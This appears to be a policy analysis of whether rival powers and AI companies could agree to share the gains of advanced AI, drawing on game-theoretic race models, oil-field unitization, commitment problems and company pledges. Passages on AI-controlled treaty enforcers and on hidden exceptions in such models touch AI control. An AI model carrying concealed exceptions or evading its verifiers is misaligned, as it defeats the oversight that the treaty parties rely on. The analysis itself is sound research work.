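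The two great powers should pay the outsider to keep quiet until they have insured one another. If they have even odds and square-root utility, signing an equal split first gives each 5,000 units for certain. If the outsider names the winner before they sign, there is no deal, and each power faces an even chance of 10,000 units or 1. Beforehand, each values that gamble at only 2,550 units, so each would give up as much as 2,450 units to delay the announcement. With logarithmic utility, each would give up as much as 4,900 (own arithmetic).

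Knowing who would win the AI race would be very valuable to either government if the other didn't know. The United States, for example, could refuse to sign a sharing deal if it secretly learned that it would win, and hurry to sign if it learned that it would lose. Both governments therefore have a reason to spend heavily on finding out who is ahead, even if each would prefer that neither knew.

According to the blog post, Hirshleifer's result "flies in the face of common sense and experience". The information people usually encounter can help them produce more or avoid harm, but the community Hirshleifer describes can use information only to decide who gets what. News about the AI race affects both who gets what and the risk of harm, because it changes what the leader will agree to and how carefully each side develops the technology.

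Small pieces of news reduce the joint gain from a deal only slightly. With square-root utility, a test result that moved the odds from 50% to 60% would cut that gain from 49% of the prize to 47% (own arithmetic).

### How knowledge of the gap changes the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to model this. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

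Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Knowing nobody's capability is always at least as safe as the other two cases. For example, two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows any team's capability. The chance of disaster is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's (both figures calculated for this report from the paper's formulas). With low enmity and a low μ, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

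When capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would be worth about s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. It stops competing when these are equal, which happens at s = Δ/e. With enmity of 1, a known gap of 0.2 leads to an 80% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.8 to a 20% chance. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader takes no risk.

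The goals of safety and sharing conflict when both sides know how close the race is. Sharing offers the most in a close race, but knowing it is close also makes it the most dangerous kind of race to be in while they negotiate.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so that the better performer does not always win. They find that making everyone's capabilities public is safer than leaving each state to know only its own, except in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, the switch happens at a decisiveness of 6. They explain that states compete less when they discover a wide gap but cut corners when they discover a narrow one. When luck matters more, states gain less from cutting corners, so the first effect outweighs the second.

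People who expect advanced AI to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage usually also expect a decisive race, where a lead of a given size has the most effect on who is likely to win. Public knowledge of rivals' capabilities is also most dangerous in such a race. But the prize could be enormous even if winning it depends heavily on luck. In that case, rivals could publish their capabilities, race more safely, and still be uncertain enough about who will win to want insurance against losing.

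A hostile laggard may not behave as calmly as these models suggest. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe. In that model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related model in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A government that expected to be at its rival's mercy might accept almost any technical risk to avoid that, and showing it exactly how far behind it was would not make it more cautious.

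### Models that start with level rivals

Two recent models of the race between the United States and China leave out the gap between the two countries, so they can't show what happens as one side pulls ahead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries that each choose between a careful approach and a faster, riskier one. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either has rushed, both also lose c. A country that is careful while its rival rushes gets AGI first with probability x, which is less than half.

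If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, both countries rush, though each would be better off if neither did. If it is smaller, the outcome is stable whether both rush or both are careful. For example, with x at 0.3, a gap of 100 between the prizes and a cost of 10, the left side is 20 and both rush. A sharing deal that narrowed the gap to 40 would reduce it to 8 (own arithmetic). Both could then safely be careful if each believed the other would be, but a country that expected its rival to rush would still do better by rushing too. Beliefs about what the rival will do are the ones that matter here, because the model assumes that both countries share the same information about everything else. The paper suggests private information and differing perceptions as extensions.

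*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two equal powers deciding when to deploy AGI. Waiting makes the technology safer, but the power that deploys first takes most of the prize. A disaster would hurt both powers equally whichever of them caused it, so the damage cancels out when each compares leading with following. Suppose deployment costs 10, succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise causes damage of 500 to each side. A power that gets nothing by coming second will race to deploy once the prize is worth 12.5, although it should expect a loss unless the prize is worth at least 137.5 (own arithmetic). If the powers were going to share the prize equally, the pressure to deploy first would disappear.

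Tan also considers optimism about safety, since each power may think itself the safer developer. If a government in the example believed that its rival's AI would succeed with probability 0.7 rather than 0.8, beating the rival would be worth an extra 50 to it, because that would make a disaster less likely. That is more than the whole cost of deployment, so the government would race however small the prize. Both sides can hold this belief at once, and it could persist even if an accurate public measurement showed who was ahead.

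Tan considers a known gap only in an informal discussion of monitoring, which does not follow from the equations. Reliable monitoring could calm a race early on, because a leader who saw that its rival was years away would have time to be careful. Near the end, it could make the race more dangerous, because a laggard who saw that the leader was about to deploy might release an unsafe system in desperation.

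### Bargains that a visible lead makes easier

Stafford and Trager examine a deal that depends on one side being ahead. In their model, two states accumulate discoveries, and the first to reach an unknown threshold obtains transformative AI, defined as a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Each round of research may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both states. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard gets better technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure of reaching the threshold first.

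If the everyday benefits of new discoveries are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will not compete, and it may give up even if the leader offers it nothing. When those benefits are larger, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and a deal may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one illustrated case, both states prefer to cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard thinks its chance of winning is too good to stop, and at three or more, the leader sees too little threat to share. The published abstract of *The IAEA Solution* gives this pattern as the general result when the rewards for coming first are high.

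A visible lead can help rivals agree by persuading the weaker one to stop racing. But the agreement is closer to a deal on pace, in which the leader pays the laggard, than to a deal to share AI. The laggard gives up its chance at the main prize and still suffers the harm of losing it. In this result, the leader pays for relief from competition and accidents, so it stops paying when the laggard falls too far behind to pose either threat.

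Bova and colleagues add the Windfall Clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model and assume that either every firm joins or none does. They compare a clause that firms choose before they know their capabilities with one they choose afterwards. They find, surprisingly, that knowing who is ahead often makes it easier to find a clause that every firm wants. A leader with a close rival runs a high risk of disaster. If both pledge away part of the prize, the rival is less eager to overtake the leader, so both can be safer.

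Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 without a clause, and the firms regard donated profits as 40% as bad as a disaster. By pledging 62.5% of its winnings, the leader can make complete safety its best choice and raise its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.75. If its lead were wide enough that it would choose a safety level of 0.9 anyway, it would need to pledge only about 16%, and its payoff would rise from 0.90 to about 0.94 (own arithmetic from the paper's formulas). A leader far enough ahead to take no risk even without a clause gains nothing from signing.

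A deal can therefore remain possible after rivals learn who is ahead, and the chance of one disappears only as the lead becomes comfortable. Until then, the danger of the race gives firms a reason to make a deal. As with the disaster example in the previous section, an enforceable deal on pace could remove that danger without anyone giving up profits. The result also depends on firms becoming much more careful when the prize is smaller. Firms in the model behave this way, but nobody has observed it in AI companies.

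### Oil fields before and after drilling

These models are not evidence of how real negotiators behave when they learn who holds the better position. Oil companies have often faced a version of this problem.

Several companies often lease land above the same oil reservoir. Each has a reason to pump quickly before its neighbours drain the oil, so together they drill too many wells and lose pressure that would have brought more oil to the surface. They can avoid this by forming a unit, in which one company operates the whole reservoir and all of them divide the profits by a formula they negotiate. This can multiply total production by two to five.

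Yet companies have often failed to agree. In *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, Libecap and Wiggins (1985) studied Oklahoma, Texas and federal land in Wyoming between 1948 and 1975. Even in 1975, only 38% of Oklahoma's oil and 20% of Texas's came from units that covered a whole reservoir.

The main obstacle is agreeing on a formula for dividing the profits. Before anyone drills, the companies know about equally little about which leases are valuable, and can use a simple measure such as acreage. Once they drill, each company learns about its own lease, and may know things about the rock that it cannot easily prove to the others. Every company then has a reason to argue for the formula that favors it. In the companion paper *Oil field unitization*, Wiggins and Libecap (1985) attribute the failures to this sort of imperfect information. The laboratory bargaining study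 *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization* also finds that it affects the companies' shares and undermines their contracts.

On federal land, government leasing rules encouraged companies to form units while they were still exploring. That makes Wyoming the natural example of early agreement, but comparing it with other states doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the states' rules for holdouts also differed. Oklahoma, unlike Texas, could compel a reluctant minority to join a unit.

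The oil fields are good evidence that a large joint gain does not guarantee a deal, and that private knowledge of one's own position makes a deal harder to reach. AI companies with unreleased models resemble leaseholders with private drilling results. But the oil cases are much weaker evidence about Hirshleifer's problem. A unit produces more oil even after everyone knows whose lease is best, so the oil companies still gain from a late agreement, and public data that settled the value of every lease might make bargaining easier. Public proof that one side would win the AI race would leave the winner no reason to share. The oil companies could also rely on courts to enforce whatever formula they chose.

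### Treaties before countries know their stakes

Economists have studied the same question for environmental treaties, using models rather than records of negotiations. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) models three countries that do not yet know how much each will benefit from cutting pollution. If they negotiate while their prospects look alike, all three have a reason to cooperate. Once they learn that some will benefit more than others, a country with less at stake may prefer to stay out and benefit from the cleaner air the others pay for. The countries do better on average by negotiating early.

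*Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) also finds that the prospect of learning generally reduces what a treaty can achieve. In its model, however, the countries are uncertain about how harmful pollution is for all of them, so learning does not separate winners from losers. Early agreement can therefore have advantages other than insurance between rivals.

Na and Shin's setting is closer to a sharing deal, since the countries start out alike and later learn that they differ. The reason for refusing is different, though. A country that leaves an environmental treaty hopes to benefit from what the others do, and they might persuade it to stay with a payment smaller than what they would lose if it left. The likely winner of the AI race would refuse because it expected to own nearly everything, and a rival about to lose would have little left to offer it.

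## Whether the winner would keep a deal, or share without one

The likely winner may have as little reason to keep an old sharing deal as to sign a new one. No court can force a great power to keep a deal, so a deal between great powers has to be self-enforcing, meaning each side must do better by keeping it than by breaking it, even after one has pulled ahead.

### When a deal enforces itself

Game theorists study such promises with repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice again and again. Suppose each party receives c in every year that both keep the deal. A party that cheats gets a larger amount d that year, but the other then stops cooperating, and both receive only n in every later year. Each values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's, so a patient party has a δ close to 1. Keeping the deal is worth c/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth d + δn/(1 − δ). The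 deal holds when

δ ≥ (d − c) / (d − n).

If c is 10, d is 16 and n is 4, the threshold is 0.5, so a party will keep the deal if it cares about next year at least half as much as it cares about this year.

The parties keep this deal only because they fear losing future cooperation, and that fear disappears if cheating once wins everything for good. The cheater then gets 16 every year instead of 10, so cheating is better for it at any value of δ. A more patient party is even more tempted to cheat, because it puts more weight on the extra 6 it would receive in every future year.

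Suppose a power in the 10,000-unit example has agreed to an even split but could still try to seize everything. The attempt would succeed with probability q and otherwise leave it with 1 unit. It would break the deal if q were above about 0.92 with logarithmic utility or 0.70 with square-root utility, the same thresholds above which it would have refused an even split in the first place. Signing alone therefore doesn't change its incentives, and unless the deal also changes what each side can do, it will last only as long as both would be willing to sign it again.

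### When power shifts quickly

Fearon traced some wars to the same difficulty. A rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but its neighbour has no reason to believe this and may prefer to fight while its odds are still tolerable. The political scientist Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He argued that bargaining can break down when power shifts so far and so fast that nothing the rising side can hand over today makes up for what its rival is about to lose.

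Suppose two states, one of them declining, are dividing a territory that yields 1 unit of income a year, and each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. All the income, including this year's, is then worth 10 units. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5, at a cost of 0.5 units, so fighting is worth 4.5 to it. Its rival can offer it at most all of this year's income. After that, the declining state will get only what it could expect from fighting at its reduced strength. If its chance of winning falls only to 0.45 next year, peace is worth 4.6 and it accepts. If its chance falls to 0.10, peace is worth 1.45 and it fights now (own arithmetic).

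Two powers whose relative strength changes by a few points a year could maintain a sharing deal by adjusting its terms over time. If AI greatly accelerated its own development, one side's chances of winning might change by tens of points between two rounds of talks, and no adjustment would be large enough. The side falling behind could ask for payment in advance, but a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could take the payment back.

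### Ways to bind the winner

Enforcement does not have to be perfect. As Forethought points out, parties can accept some chance that an attractive deal will fail. Suppose a power with an even chance of winning the race is offered half of the 10,000 units to stop racing, and would be left with 1 unit if the other side broke its promise. It should sign if it thinks the other side will keep the deal with a probability above about 54% with logarithmic utility, or 71% with square-root utility (own arithmetic).

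One proposal is for the two powers to expand at the same rate, watch each other closely, and answer small violations with small retaliations. This would keep the contest close to a repeated game in which cooperation can last. According to Moorhouse, each side must be able to observe the other's capabilities, both must care enough about the future, and no single violation can be decisive. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons relied on satellites to observe capabilities, and START also used inspectors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped keep any single violation from being decisive by limiting defences, which kept each side vulnerable to the other and made defection less attractive.

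The arrangement would fail if a power could build the decisive technology in secret. It also becomes harder to police as growth speeds up. Suppose both powers agree to double their capabilities every year, but one secretly doubles every six months. If inspectors take a year to catch it, the cheater will be twice as strong as its rival. If the agreed pace is a doubling every month and the cheater doubles twice as often, the same delay leaves it about 4,000 times as strong (own arithmetic). Inspections that were fast enough for nuclear arms control could be far too slow for a deal on advanced AI.

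The powers could instead make a series of shorter deals, renegotiating each time one expires. No single promise would be so large, but each renewal could set off the same race as any other expiry date. If they divide the surplus equally each time and have logarithmic utility, a power with even odds of winning at renewal gets 5,000 units. It gets about 5,790 if its odds are 80%, and about 8,150 if they are 95% (own arithmetic). Going from 80% to 95% is worth three times as much as going from 50% to 80%, so the side already ahead has the most to gain from racing just before a renewal. Each stage also has to be short enough that nobody can win before it ends. And if everyone knows which stage will be the last, fear of losing future cooperation cannot restrain anyone in that stage, which also weakens the stage before it.

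AI might make promises more binding. Soviet engineers built a system known as "Dead Hand" to launch a nuclear counterstrike even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Forethought suggests that AI systems could similarly commit a country to retaliate, but in proportion to the violation. A power could also install systems that would damage its own side if it broke the deal. In the 10,000-unit example, a winner that shared would keep 5,000 units, so such a system would need to be able to destroy more than half of the prize to make cheating worse than sharing.

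The other side would have to check that the system would do this, and hidden exceptions in an AI model could be as hard to find as a hidden weapons programme. The winner would also have to be unable to switch the system off, although by then the winner would probably have better tools for doing so than anyone had when the system was designed.

Both powers might trust an enforcer they built together. Moorhouse imagines an impartial military strong enough to deter either side from breaking the treaty, controlled by AI systems bound to uphold it. Historically, any such force would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture, but he thinks a jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The enforcer would still have to grow with the two powers, or one would eventually outgrow it. A mistake in its design could also leave both facing an army that neither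 controlled.

Rivals could go further and merge their projects. The members of the European Union gradually pooled their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. Goldstein and Salib propose that rival powers develop frontier AI together. If neither had a separate project, neither would have a private lead to exploit. The partners could still copy what they learned and leave, though, and the country that hosted the data centres could seize them. The leader would also have to give up its advantage on the first day instead of after it has won. That makes its promise easier to believe, but the leader may be much less willing to make it.

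The two proposals that depend on AI also have a timing problem. A sharing deal is most valuable early, when AI systems are too immature and untested to rely on as enforcers. Forethought adds that such mechanisms may seem too strange to the officials who would have to approve them. The parties could begin with inspections and balanced growth and add AI enforcement later, but the leader would then have to accept tighter constraints just as it was becoming able to do without the deal.

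### What companies did as their prospects improved

Several AI companies have made, and later changed, promises that would require the biggest sacrifices if the companies succeeded. Like the Windfall Clause, these were commitments that companies made while such success still looked remote, though none was a deal between rivals to divide the gains.

When OpenAI set up its commercial arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit that had founded the company. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, the restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap, made OpenAI a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), and gave the nonprofit a 26% stake.

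Whether the nonprofit gained from this depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI earned $1.2 trillion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the cap, compared with $312 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI earned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap, compared with $2.6 trillion from its stake (own arithmetic). The nonprofit gave up the most in the case the cap was meant for, in which one company earns more than any company before it. OpenAI said the nonprofit would get more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would make up some of the difference.

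Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in May 2025 that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. On this account, OpenAI dropped the promise because a single winner had become less likely, not because it saw victory coming. But OpenAI also needed a great deal of money, and investors will pay more for shares without a cap, so both explanations could be true. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026), published four months after the restructuring, announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion. A limit on profits costs little when a laboratory has hardly any, and far more at that size.

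OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, contained a different sort of promise. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology, and OpenAI and its nonprofit board could decide what to do with it. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording over seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

| Date of terms | How the parties would know that AGI had arrived | What would then happen to Microsoft's rights |
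|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No precise test in the public announcement | Microsoft would commercialise only "pre-AGI" technologies |
| 2023, according to press reports | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most its earliest investors could receive | Its rights to the technology would lapse |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent panel of experts would verify it | Its exclusive rights would end, and so would its access to confidential research methods if 2030 had not come first |
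| April 2026 | No test | No effect |

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced its new investment, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later, they dropped the AGI clause. Under the amended agreement (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.

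Microsoft says the change gives both companies flexibility and greater predictability. Another explanation is a commercial dispute. Of the $110 billion, $50 billion was to come from Amazon, which competes directly with Microsoft in cloud computing. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might contest OpenAI's arrangement with Amazon but took no legal action. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* notes that OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer has to worry that a panel of experts will end its rights. Ámbito puts Microsoft's revenue from its agreements with OpenAI at $10 billion for the quarter that ended in September 2026, including payments for cloud services.

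The history of the clause suggests that it is hard to write a sharing deal that takes effect when someone "wins". The parties started with a trigger that nobody could measure, tried a profit figure and then a panel, and finally replaced the trigger with fixed dates. Two rival powers would find it harder to agree on a test, and couldn't ask a court to interpret it.

Anthropic made a promise about the pace of its AI development in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with required safeguards. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

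Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the tests weren't good enough. Governments had been slow to act on safety and were now focused on competitiveness. And one company might not be able to achieve some of the stricter safeguards alone. The new policy adds that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

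According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. One critic, responding to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

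Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the pledge had never been unconditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second allowed it if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also say the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very costly pause. A power that would owe its rival half the world once it "won" would have a much stronger reason to deny that it had won.

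Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last as long as Anthropic needed to make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risks, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. A visible lead makes this promise easier to keep, because a company that is far ahead can wait with less risk of being overtaken, but a promise to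 share the prize becomes harder to keep as the lead grows, because the company would give up more.

Anthropic has also slowed down when no pledge required it to. At the end of November 2026, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, it paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

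OpenAI and Anthropic both explained their decisions by pointing to strong competitors, so their record is evidence about companies that feared falling behind. Nobody has yet seen how a company that was sure of winning would treat a promise to share. Whether anyone had a right to object may matter more. Microsoft held a contract and received new rights when it gave up old ones, and the OpenAI nonprofit received shares in place of the cap. No outside party held a comparable right to Anthropic's pause, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge on its own.

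### Sharing because it costs little

The loser might still get something without a deal, because the winner could be rich enough to share at almost no cost to itself. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a world economy so large that 5% of its output would give every person $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and other services. The economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. They argue that it could be crucially important for a state that rich to give away 0.1% of its income instead of nothing, while the difference between 0.1% and 10% might not matter so much.

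The same is true in Moorhouse's example. If a winner with logarithmic utility gave away 100 of its 10,000 units, its utility would fall from 4 to 3.996. The loser would go from 1 unit to 101, and its utility would rise from 0 to about 2, half of what it would have had by winning. If both powers expected this gift in advance, they would gain less from an early deal. At even odds, the surplus would fall from 98% of the prize to 80%, or from 49% to 40% with square-root utility (own arithmetic). Most of the reason for an early deal would remain, because the loser would still get only about 1% of the units, far less than half.

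But the winner would still need a motive to share, even if sharing took little of its wealth. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a planner who weighs animal welfare against cheap meat. As the economy grows, the planner will eventually protect animals if it cares about them even slightly, but never will if it doesn't care at all. Likewise, a winner that was indifferent to its former rival could keep everything however rich it became, and a hostile one might even give up some of its own wealth to keep the rival poor.

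The gift would also be a significant sacrifice for some winners. A government that wanted to settle as many star systems as possible, and valued the last one as much as the first, would lose 1% of everything it cared about if it gave up 1% of them.

One moral argument for sharing doesn't depend on the cost. Building superintelligent AI could endanger everyone, even people who have never heard of it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan. They argue that she bears part of the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she receive part of the benefit. This gives the winner a reason to compensate people everywhere, including in the rival country, but the girl has no way to collect if the winner disagrees.

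A generous winner would also tend to share money rather than power. It could give everyone a comfortable income and still make every important decision itself, and it might refuse to hand over anything that could help a rival challenge it later. The recipients would depend on the goodwill of the winner and its successors. This may give people who mainly want to live well most of what a sharing deal could have offered, but it offers very little to those who want power itself to be shared.

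### Honouring a bargain that nobody made

A more unusual argument is that a winner might have reason to share because it would have agreed to earlier. The argument comes from counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov posed on LessWrong in 2009. In the puzzle, a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the being asks you for $100.

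Paying now gains you nothing, since you already know how the coin landed. But before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays, because that policy returns $4,950 on average and refusing returns nothing. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in the same year, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned how things turned out, so it pays.

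In the AI race, the coin flip corresponds to who wins. Before the outcome is known, each power would prefer that whoever wins shares the prize equally. An updateless winner might therefore give its rival half without a signed deal, because the rival would have done the same if it had won.

This last claim is the weakest part of the argument. The being in the puzzle can predict your choice and makes its payment depend on it, whereas governments are poor at predicting what their rivals would do after winning. A policy of sharing is worthwhile only if it makes the rival more likely to share if the rival wins. At even odds, with an equal split, it would have to raise that probability by about 8 percentage points with logarithmic utility, and by about 42 points with square-root utility (own arithmetic). If the rival would share anyway, or would never share, a purely self-interested winner should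 keep everything, even on updateless reasoning. Advanced AI systems might inspect or predict each other well enough to make one's sharing depend on the other's, but a decision by today's leaders to share would probably have little connection with what their rivals would have done.

It is also unclear how much the winner would owe. A country with even odds of winning in one year and 90% odds in the next would have struck a different bargain in each. With logarithmic utility and an equal division of the surplus, it would have kept 5,000 units under the first bargain and about 7,000 under the second. The theory does not clearly determine which year's bargain should apply, and a winner deciding for itself how much it owes would be tempted to choose the later one.

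Many people reject the theory's advice because they think it is irrational to give up something valuable for the sake of an outcome they know didn't happen. Someone who doubts the theory can still have a reason to adopt an updateless policy, since it will benefit them on average if others can predict it, but that reason applies only before the coin is tossed. A government that accepted it while the race was still undecided could make its promise in a public treaty, which would let its rival inspect the promise and make the same one.

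## How clear the lead is among AI companies

A treaty to share advanced AI has to come before anyone knows who will win. AI companies rarely stay in first place for long in tests of released models.

### First place keeps changing hands

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus. Their median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days.

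These 17 changes overstate how open the contest was, because often a company's new model was passing its own older one. On the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI held first place throughout the year to June 2026, except for about three weeks in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead (by our count). Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes between companies from early 2024 to November 2026, or about one every three months.

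Many of the leads were also tiny. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top, even one well within the margin of error. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 points apart, while the uncertainty range around each score was more than 11 points wide.

| Company | Best model in June 2026 | Score | Time behind the leader (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
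| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | about a week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 10 months |

The last column is based on an assumed rate of progress of 15 points a year, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's models improved before October 2025. On that measure, two companies were level and two more were less than half a year behind.

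Which company leads can depend on the tests used. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, put Claude Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model. By September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53, according to a copy of the announcement kept by the newsletter The Code. In late November Anthropic was ahead again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta between it and the best Chinese model. Fable 5 had scored 64.9 in June, but Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since then, so the two scores aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 also leads Epoch AI's index, at 174, after a jump that Globaia thinks could be a one-off or the start of a steeper climb.

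Today's leader is more likely to be the final winner if the race ends soon. Suppose the lead changes hands every three months on average, and each of four rivals is equally likely to take it. Today's leader would then have a 43% chance of being ahead in three months, 27% in six months and 21% in a year, compared with 20% for a company picked at random from the five (own arithmetic). In reality the lead is shared less evenly, since neither Meta nor xAI held it at any point in the year to June 2026. Still, if the race has years to run, these rankings are weak evidence about who will win it.

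The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two possible explanations for the short leads. Competition may have become fiercer, or GPT-4 may have been an unusually large step that took rivals a year to match. In the second case, another large step could bring back a long lead.

### Who has the computing power

Compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, moves between companies more slowly than first place in a ranking does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five largest American developers was using at the end of 2025. The unit is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

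| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The compute ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap so much that either could have had the most. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, so Anthropic reached the top of the newest rankings while third in compute. That counts against predicting the winner from compute alone. But OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and its models may not reflect that spending yet.

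Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns much of the computing capacity it uses. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX now also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, although its own AI division competes with both. In July 2026, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, called Anthropic the leader in AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic podría superar a SpaceX para la mayor salida a bolsa* (2026).

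A leading AI company can lose its lead for reasons unrelated to its research. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary said that no military contractor could do business with it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that this would have ended Anthropic's time as a leading developer if Amazon and Microsoft had been forced to drop it. Anthropic read the order much more narrowly, and most lawyers who commented agreed with Anthropic. A market forecast of Anthropic's value at its stock market listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within days.

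Ownership figures support the view that the field has already narrowed. One Epoch AI estimate is that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, also from Epoch AI, puts their share above 70% and Google's alone at about a quarter. A newcomer wanting to train a leading model would probably have to rent compute from one of these companies, two of which are also in the race.

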